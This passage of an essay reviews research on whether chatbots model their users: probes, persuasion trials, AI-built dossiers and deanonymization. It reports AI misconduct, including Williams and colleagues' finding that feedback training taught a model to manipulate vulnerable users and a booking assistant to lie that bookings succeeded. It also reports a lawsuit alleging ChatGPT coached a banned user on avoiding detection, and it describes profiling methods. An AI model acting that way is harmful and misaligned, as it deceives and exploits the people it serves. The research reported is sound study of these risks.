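The wording-only score is what Garg calls the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from everything in the conversation, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe can show that the model has worked something out only by scoring inside that gap:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg could not estimate the ceiling here and set it to 1, the highest possible value. For gender, the rounded scores give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, and the unrounded scores give 0.27. The wording classifier gets 8 conversations in 100 wrong, and the probe gets 2 fewer wrong.

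Even this small advantage may be noise, since the 95% interval for the wording classifier's score on gender runs from 0.89 to 0.94. For education the formula gives a negative number, because the probe scored lower than the wording classifier. The wording classifier leaves so little room for improvement that a difference of a point or two changes the ratio a lot. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison, in which each of these probes scored within the margin of error of a classifier that only counted words and letters.

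The user's side of the conversation alone produced nearly the same scores. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy on gender fell to 0.76. The classifier had evidently learned some features of GPT-3.5's style that were unrelated to gender.

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies do not establish that Llama-2 has a user model, so it may still have one. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording does not give away the attribute being inferred.

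Some other claims about what language models represent did better on the same test. Max Tegmark and Samuel Marks trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right 97% of the time when tested on Spanish–English translations, while Garg's wording classifier scored 49%, no better than chance. Evidence that a user model stayed accurate when the subject of conversation changed would be much more convincing than the scores in the table.

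Garg's method also doesn't challenge the steering experiments, since it does not test whether a model uses the information in its activations. The control probes steered the answers best, but scored below the wording classifier on all four attributes. A probe's accuracy in reading an attribute such as age is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's behaviour.

### Beer, miso soup and clothing design

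The models that wrote Chen and colleagues' conversations also often conveyed gender or class through stereotypes, which made it impossible to isolate the stereotypes' effect. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) controlled for this with 14,000 conversations built from templates. The simulated user either stated an attribute at the start ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no personal information, then spent six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or how to answer friends' jokes. Some items were neutral, such as bread, while others matched a stereotype found in earlier research, such as beer for men, miso soup for Asian people or going to the mall for teenagers.

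They trained their probes only on the introductions, including some with no personal information. A wording classifier trained on the same introductions would have learned nothing about beer, so any link between beer and men had to come from the language model. This is closer to the test Garg later asked for.

The study tested versions of Gemma, Llama and OLMo with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When users said nothing about themselves, all three models drew on stereotypes to infer who they were, especially their gender and race. For some groups, the models did this even when the user had stated the opposite. In one example, a man says he is male and talks about clothing design, and Gemma comes to treat him as a woman.

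The researchers also measured which group each model gave the highest probability when completing a sentence about the user. After six neutral rounds, the user's stated socioeconomic status was still the most probable completion at least 99% of the time in every model, but stated gender was the most probable only 69% of the time in Gemma. Steering with the probe's weights moved the models back towards what users had said about themselves.

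These results support step 2, but the chatbots' picture of the user is crude. It contains what the user has said, sometimes replaced by stereotypes about what similar people enjoy. Such a picture could easily be insulting, but it would be much less useful for finding the weak points that step 3 is about, because two men who both like beer may fear entirely different things.

### Real conversations are less revealing

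In June 2026, in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, several of the same researchers turned to conversations with real people (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026). They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between various chatbots and 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who reported their own characteristics. The researchers gave each conversation to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and asked it to choose the user's group on seven attributes. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial subjects.

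The scores below are roughly the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows what Kimi would have scored by always naming the largest group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
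| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi beat the simple guess only on gender and English proficiency, which is visible in any paragraph a person writes. On education it did far worse than someone guessing without reading the conversations. It also leaned heavily towards common answers such as "male" and "18–34 years old". Kimi might have done better with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had turned off to save computing costs.

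In some of the later layers, probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, usually beat both random guessing and always picking the largest group, but not by much. With only two equally common groups, the best probes scored about 70, compared with about 50 for guessing.

Two things help explain the difference from the synthetic conversations. First, a language model told to write a conversation that reflects a woman's gender will put her gender into it, whereas a real woman who wants help with an email mostly writes about the email. Second, the synthetic users were spread across the groups by design, but real participants cluster in a few, so always guessing the largest group is hard to beat. PRISM also offers only one conversation at a time. A chatbot that keeps notes on its user for a year has much more to go on, and language models come close to human performance when they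 guess personal details from social media posts.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then looked at whether people in different groups got different advice. They added questions, such as what starting salary to ask for in a given job, to the end of real conversations. Where the difference was statistically significant, the average recommended salary differed by about $360 between the most distinct groups. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. Most of the variation followed the topic of the earlier conversation. Two users of Gemma from the same group who had discussed the same topic got recommendations that differed by $1,494 on average. This rose to $1,508 if they belonged to different groups and to $1,678 if they had discussed different topics.

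People who had been talking about luxury travel were told to ask for more, and people who had been talking about job hunting were told to ask for less. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, so they receive slightly lower figures on average, even if the model has not inferred their age. Some of the links are hard to explain. For example, users who had discussed their pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

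This complicates step 2, because an answer that varies from person to person looks like evidence that the chatbot has a model of the user. Much of what feels like personal treatment may only be carried over from the previous topic of conversation. The effect on the young job hunter who asks for too little money is the same either way.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

A company can build a system separate from its language model to infer things about its users. In January 2026 OpenAI began using one to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI says the system uses the age the user has given, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how they use the service over time. If it estimates that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI said it would apply the same restrictions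 when it was unsure of a user's age.

Step 2 needs no probe for this kind of system, because the system's whole purpose is to guess something about the user. The guess is also meant to protect that user. Few people would call a shopkeeper a threat for judging from a boy's face that he is too young to buy vodka. But a list of accounts that probably belong to children would be valuable to the people children need protection from. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can correct the error by submitting a selfie for an age check, but that means handing over more information.

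### The account OpenAI closed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a staff member before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI had closed the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. The company told the Associated Press that it had identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered alerting the Canadian police (*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who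 had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that the company's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, despite a system meant to catch people who return after a ban. O'Leary wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date. She said the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

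In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). In September teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that it knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

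In this case, people blamed a company for failing to act on what it had seen. A correct judgement of this user, passed on in time, might have saved lives, which counts against treating the capacity to observe and judge people as a threat in itself. The automated system had flagged her, and humans made the decision now in dispute. An amended complaint filed on 8 December alleges that OpenAI's own threat specialists had urged it to call the police and that the company refused, partly for fear of liability. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reported these allegations and a statement in which OpenAI called the massacre an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it would keep working with governments and the police.

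The complaint also faults ChatGPT's own replies, quoting logs in which it engages with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year and gives her advice about firearms. From her second account, she allegedly told it that OpenAI had closed the first for violent content, and it coached her on avoiding detection. Another OpenAI system had already treated her messages as a warning. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT kept helping her even after she had told it the most important fact about herself, so it did not need to infer anything.

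According to the complaint, ChatGPT's advice included presenting violent prompts as fiction. That makes OpenAI's new, looser criteria for referring users to the police harder to apply, because thriller writers also ask how a killer would carry out a murder. If OpenAI refers more users on weaker evidence, the police may hear about the next attacker in time, but they will also receive reports about some people who are only writing fiction.

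## Experiments on whether knowing the listener makes AI more persuasive

If step 3 is right, a chatbot that knows who it is talking to should change more minds than one that doesn't. Researchers can test this by giving facts about the listener to some chatbots and not others. The large trials have measured persuasion, which is only a rough measure of a chatbot's ability to find somebody's weak points, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Chatbots are still a better test of the idea than the advertisements Cambridge Analytica sold, because a chatbot can answer objections.

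### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people in the United States for short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side in writing, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received a profile listing the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" in its arguments. They ran 150 debates of each of the four types. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

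GPT-4 with a profile did best. Compared with human opponents who had no profile, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An even chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which as a probability is:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

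When GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. The 81% figure is an increase in odds, not in the number of people convinced. If 30 people in 100 agreed with a human opponent after a debate, that increase would raise the number to about 44.

This comparison can't test step 3, because it replaces a person with a machine and adds a profile at the same time. Testing that step requires comparing GPT-4 with a profile to GPT-4 without one. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) wrote in an *Author Correction* that September that they had made a calculation error and the difference was not significant (P = 0.07). They estimate that the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. Converted in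 the same way, this means that GPT-4 with a profile would beat GPT-4 without one in about 60% of unequal cases, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%, so the profile may have helped a great deal or not at all.

Human opponents did no better with a profile than without one, though they had only a few minutes to read and use it. GPT-4's writing style hardly changed when it had a profile. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile affected which issues GPT-4 raised, but they did not establish this.

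### Personalisation compared with other ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

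The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They used the same data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will change the person's mind most. The chatbot then sent that reply.

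Across all three, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points. Someone who started at 40 would end up at about 48.5 after an ordinary conversation and 48.9 after a personalised one. No method of personalisation added more than a point.

Other changes had much larger effects. The table includes post-training, which is whatever training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

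| Change | Points gained | Effect without the change | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.34 | 27% |
| Adding a persuasion reward model to open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Using a version of GPT-4o with newer post-training | 3.50 | 8.62 | 41% |

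The most effective changes mostly worked by adding factual claims to a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, knowing a listener's politics, age and reasons had about the same effect as one or two more claims.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers instructed the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points. The model would then make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

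The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. A campaign that wanted to mislead voters could still use such a system on all of them without knowing anything about them. The four-step argument does not cover this route to harm.

### Why the two studies differ on personalisation

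Since the correction, the two results conflict less than they seemed to. Salvi and colleagues' wide interval easily includes a benefit as small as the one in the British trial. Their best-known figure also used human opponents for comparison, which makes the profile look more important than it may have been. Personalisation may likewise have looked too important in political experiments by Lin and colleagues, summarised in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). It was the most effective strategy in an analysis of three experiments, but a fourth, which compared tailored with untailored answers, found no significant difference between them.

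The length of the arguments may also matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so a profile could help it choose which arguments to use. A profile may help less when a model can make 20 claims, because one of them will probably suit the listener anyway. Neither study tested this explanation.

The untailored chatbots in the British trial also knew something about their listeners, because they could read what people typed and respond to it. The trial therefore measured the value of supplying a profile in advance, not the full value of knowing the listener. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, perhaps partly because the chatbots could answer each person's own objections. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive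 messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The profiles may have contained the wrong kind of facts. Yazan and colleagues cite Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who argue that tailoring a message to somebody's age or occupation will not work if the person doesn't consider that trait important, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. Matz had already found an effect of this kind with Facebook advertisements. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments by Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

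The 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that a system that can personalise can do everything an untailored one can and more, so the useful question is which kind of personalisation works and by how much. This is a good reason not to treat 0.43 points as a permanent limit. On the evidence so far, though, step 3 is weak for the basic demographic details that probes look for in chatbots.

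### Trials with newer models

In 2026 Yazan and colleagues tested a very obvious form of tailoring. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should follow expert advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. It told some participants that it would explain the arguments in terms of their work, studies or hobbies. For example, a keen baker might have heard them explained through comparisons with baking bread.

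The plain, neutral version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis, although an assistant that combined the two was about as persuasive as the plain version. In every group, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The result may not apply to tailoring that people don't notice, but it suggests that a machine can override expert advice without a user model.

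In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

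The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, which counts against the idea that the way to win people over is to get to know them.

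In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity. This is evidence against the broad hope that AI will be no better than trained humans at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and a small donation to a children's charity is a doubtful example of that.

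The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Persuasion also depends on the subject coming up in conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The chatbot knew the user's position and had enough time and trust to argue against it, but it had little effect because the subject seldom came up. A single openly persuasive conversation on the same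 subject was highly effective. In terms of the threat formula, the chatbot's capability was high, but its access to the user gave it few chances to use that capability.

An AI could also influence people through a relationship with them, without making any particular argument. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and some had neither. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and a chatbot can build a better picture of a user who shares more.

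### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people give up mistaken beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them and addressed each person's own version. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and a language model argued against it with facts and evidence. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether the researchers had introduced the model as an AI or as a human expert. Some tailoring is unavoidable, because arguing against someone's belief requires knowing what it is. But since every conversation addressed the belief the participant had named, the experiment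 can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

People's opinion of an AI can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT received people's mistaken answers to questions about economics and tried to persuade them of the consensus among economists. It was less successful when people thought it was politically biased. People's beliefs about a program can also increase its influence, as when ELIZA's users imagined that it understood them.

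### How training can turn a user model into manipulation

In these persuasion trials, researchers told the model to persuade, so the results show its capability rather than its propensity to manipulate people without being told to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures the two separately. An early experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), showed how ordinary-looking training could produce the propensity.

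They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, in the role of a therapist. The training worked like this:

1. A simulated user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. The model also sees some background on the user's character.
2. The model replies, and the simulated user gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
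4. The new version of the model talks to more users, and the process repeats.

In one version, 2% of the users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, and approved when it encouraged their bad habits. The rest preferred sound advice. Suppose there are 100 users, split in the same proportion, and each always responds this way. A model that gives everybody sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, and one that encourages everybody's bad habits gets 2. A model that can tell the users apart and encourages only the 2 who like it gets all 100. So the training rewards the model for identifying vulnerable people and treating them differently, although nobody asked it to.

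The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users while still giving the others appropriate advice. In this case, consistent with step 3, even a very simple user model gave the AI power over people. The AI only needed to recognise who would reward bad advice, and that was far more useful to it than age or gender was to the persuaders.

The behaviour was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were gullible, the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data.

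Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but it could backfire. In a separate test, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of travelling.

Williams and colleagues used language models instead of real users. The backgrounds given to these simulated users often hinted strongly that they were gullible, though the researchers report that the result did not depend on this. The models they studied are also old and small by current standards. But the incentive to target people comes from the feedback, so a more capable model would have the same incentive and would probably be better at recognising whom to target.

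Paid raters can be gullible too. But a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general.

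## AI agents that compile dossiers on private people

The persuasion trials gave chatbots a short profile of each listener, with details such as age and political party. An AI agent can learn far more about somebody by searching the internet, and its target may never have used a chatbot. In the studies so far, a person tells the agent whom to investigate, so the results show how far observation and analysis can go when the intention comes entirely from a human.

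### Practical obscurity and the mosaic theory

Most people leave facts about themselves scattered across the internet, such as an old forum post or a face in a cousin's wedding photographs. Anyone may look at these, but hardly anyone would spend days finding and connecting them. Lawyers call the resulting protection practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal record from journalists. Each arrest might be on file at some courthouse, but the Court treated a compiled summary differently. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives a European example. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public.

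The mosaic theory applies similar reasoning to the police. A neighbour who sees you drive past a clinic learns almost nothing, but a record of every journey you made in a month might show that you are seriously ill. On this theory, enough harmless observations can together count as a search, and American police generally need a warrant for a search under the Fourth Amendment.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's Jeep for 28 days with a GPS device. Five of the nine justices wrote that this violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but Bankston and Soltani complain in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that the five gave no clear rule for other cases. The majority opinion relied instead on the trespass the police had committed by attaching the device, and *The Drug Dealer, the Narc, and the Very Tiny Constable* criticises the Court for avoiding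 the larger question. The Court came closer to the mosaic theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of location records from a phone company. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a private person, such as an ex-husband, from paying for a dossier.

### What ordinary posts reveal

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) provided the first strong evidence that language models could weaken practical obscurity. The researchers gave nine models 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including where each person lived, what they earned and whether they were in a relationship. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and a correct answer among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. In an example modelled on real comments, a commuter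 complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 named Melbourne, the city where drivers mainly make this manoeuvre.

The two tests obtained their correct answers differently, which may help explain why these scores are so much better than Kimi K2.6's on the PRISM conversations. PRISM's participants reported their own characteristics, whereas Staab and colleagues inferred the correct answers from the Reddit comments. They scored the models only where they felt fairly certain, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers (520 × 8), or about 26%. GPT-4 therefore did well on questions that a careful human reader could also answer. The study did not measure its accuracy on the other three quarters, and the comments came from discussion groups where people were likely to give personal details.

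A human reader is the right comparison for the argument about cost. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles. They estimated that the models were 240 times as fast and cost a hundredth as much. At that speed, the same work would take about 28 minutes.

Removing obvious clues gave limited protection. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because regional slang and other context remained. A chatbot can also draw out clues in conversation. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a friendly companion with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. The simulated users were told not to reveal these, but GPT-4 inferred them correctly 59% of the time.

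### Linking an anonymous account to a name

Knowing that a Reddit user is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne is not enough to identify her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an account. In most of their experiments, the models compared an account with thousands of candidate profiles, then either chose a match or abstained.

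The researchers measured *recall*, the share of accounts with a true match that the system identifies correctly, and *precision*, the share of the system's proposed matches that are correct. A system that proposes a match only when it is very confident will have high precision and low recall.

The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best older method had a recall close to zero. If 1,000 accounts each had a true match among the candidates, the system would identify 680 of them correctly. Since 90% of the matches it names are correct, it would name about 756 people (680 / 0.9), of whom about 76 would be wrong, and abstain on the other 244 accounts. The wrongly named people could be blamed for a stranger's posts.

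Larger crowds make the task harder. When Lermen and colleagues linked profiles on the professional network LinkedIn to accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. They project about 45% for a million. Precision also suffers when the right person is not among the candidates at all:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

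Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and T is the recall. F is the share of accounts with a match for which the system names the wrong person, and N is the share of accounts without a match for which it names anybody. In the example above, T is 0.68 and F is 0.076. Suppose only one account in ten has a match and N is 0.02 (an invented figure). Precision is then 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.0076 + 0.018) ≈ 0.73, so more than a quarter of the names the system gives are wrong. An attacker can raise precision by naming fewer people. In one test, the system could keep 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it then found only about 9% of the matches.

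The figures are probably lower for people who are trying to hide. To check a match, researchers must already know who owns the account, so they either deleted the links between accounts that people had publicly connected or split one person's posts into two artificial accounts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may make the task too easy. The results also depend heavily on how much people write. Among Reddit users who discussed films, recall at 90% precision was 3% for those whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% for those with ten or more.

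The researchers also let AI agents search the open web. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the identifications they made were correct. Each user cost between $1 and $4 to investigate. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

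### Dossiers on volunteers

Three of the same researchers then worked on Paleka and colleagues' study, which appeared on 1 December 2026. Their agent takes a person's name, plus enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name, and writes a dossier on their life. It uses only sources that anyone can query, including paid services. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), the study passed an ethics review, about 140 volunteers gave informed consent, and the researchers did not release the agent.

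Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, written for a Russian security site, that the average AI-compiled dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read their own dossier in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy at an average of 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable. About 80% found at least one fact they thought would be extremely difficult to discover, and 27% expected that the information could do serious harm.

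One dossier contained timelines of two overlapping relationships, which revealed what the participant called "infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another included a father's disappearance, which most of the participant's friends did not know about. The agent also worked out a man's home address that he believed was not recorded anywhere online.

This is the best support so far for step 3, the claim about weak points. The basic facts that GPT-4 received in the debates were of doubtful use, but a blackmailer could easily use a secret affair. Still, the volunteers only estimated the harm, and nobody used a dossier against them. Lermen and colleagues describe some evidence from fraud. In an experiment by Heiding and others, AI agents collected public information about people and used it to write deceptive emails. The recipients clicked on the links about as often as when human experts wrote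 the emails.

Antipov reports that almost 97% of the participants found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a closer check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were impossible to confirm or refute. The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly suggested that one participant had exaggerated their achievements, an accusation the participant said could ruin a career. A reader who has already confirmed many of the claims in a dossier may well believe the false ones too.

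The 30-hour figure is only the volunteers' guess, but Paleka and colleagues also compared their agent with professionals. They hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on matters such as their family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators spent about four hours on each person and could use their usual paid databases and AI tools.

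| | Correct answers | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators | 55% | $284 |
| AI agent on a small budget | 55% | $16 |
| AI agent on a larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The claim that AI matches investigators at an eighteenth of the cost comes from comparing $16 for the agent with $284 for the investigators, a ratio of 17.75. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. However, the comparison covered only seven people, and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which they might do in an ordinary case.

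One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details online, including an invented girlfriend. 爱范儿 reports that the dossier described the target as deliberately creating mild confusion. Of the decoys, only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost by just 5%.

### What a million dossiers would cost

At $100 each, a million dossiers would cost $100 million. If a person needs 30 hours for each one and earns $72 an hour, each dossier would cost $2,160 and a million would cost $2.16 billion. They would take 30 million hours, or a year for 15,000 investigators working 2,000 hours each. An organisation with enough money might still struggle to find that many investigators, let alone keep them quiet.

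At a flat $100 each, a million dossiers would cost $100 million, which is too much to spend out of curiosity. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* describes Bankston and Soltani's finding that with technologies such as GPS trackers, the cost per target approaches zero as the number of targets grows. The millionth dossier, however, costs as much as the first. For now, price limits profiling on this scale, though some companies and governments could afford it.

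The fall in cost may matter more when fewer people are being investigated. A landlord with 40 applicants would have to pay $86,400 for human-made dossiers on all of them. AI-made dossiers would cost $4,000, and checking only a few specific questions would cost $640, or $16 per applicant. The landlord would want a reason to suspect an applicant before paying for a human investigation, but can afford to have AI investigate everyone and look for reasons afterwards.

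A fall in cost can therefore create a new kind of risk, but only in the sense that an old mechanism has new effects. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. The 15 questions that only the agent could answer are not good evidence of a new mechanism, since three people with four hours per case don't represent the limit of human ability.

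Bankston and Soltani proposed treating a new surveillance technique as a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper. Their proposal concerned police tracking, but AI dossiers would pass that threshold on either measure. The dossiers were 18 times cheaper in the test against investigators and about 22 times cheaper based on the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours.

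One weakness of the rule is that its result depends on what the new technique is compared with. If the price of surveillance fell by three quarters in each of two years, neither fall would count, although together they would make surveillance 16 times cheaper. The rule could also catch harmless conveniences such as online directories, which make it more than ten times cheaper to find a stranger's phone number in another city. It would be more useful to ask who is being investigated now that nobody would have bothered to investigate before. *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (Gray and Citron, 2013) comes closer to this with its concern about broad and indiscriminate surveillance.

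### Data brokers, investigators and their customers

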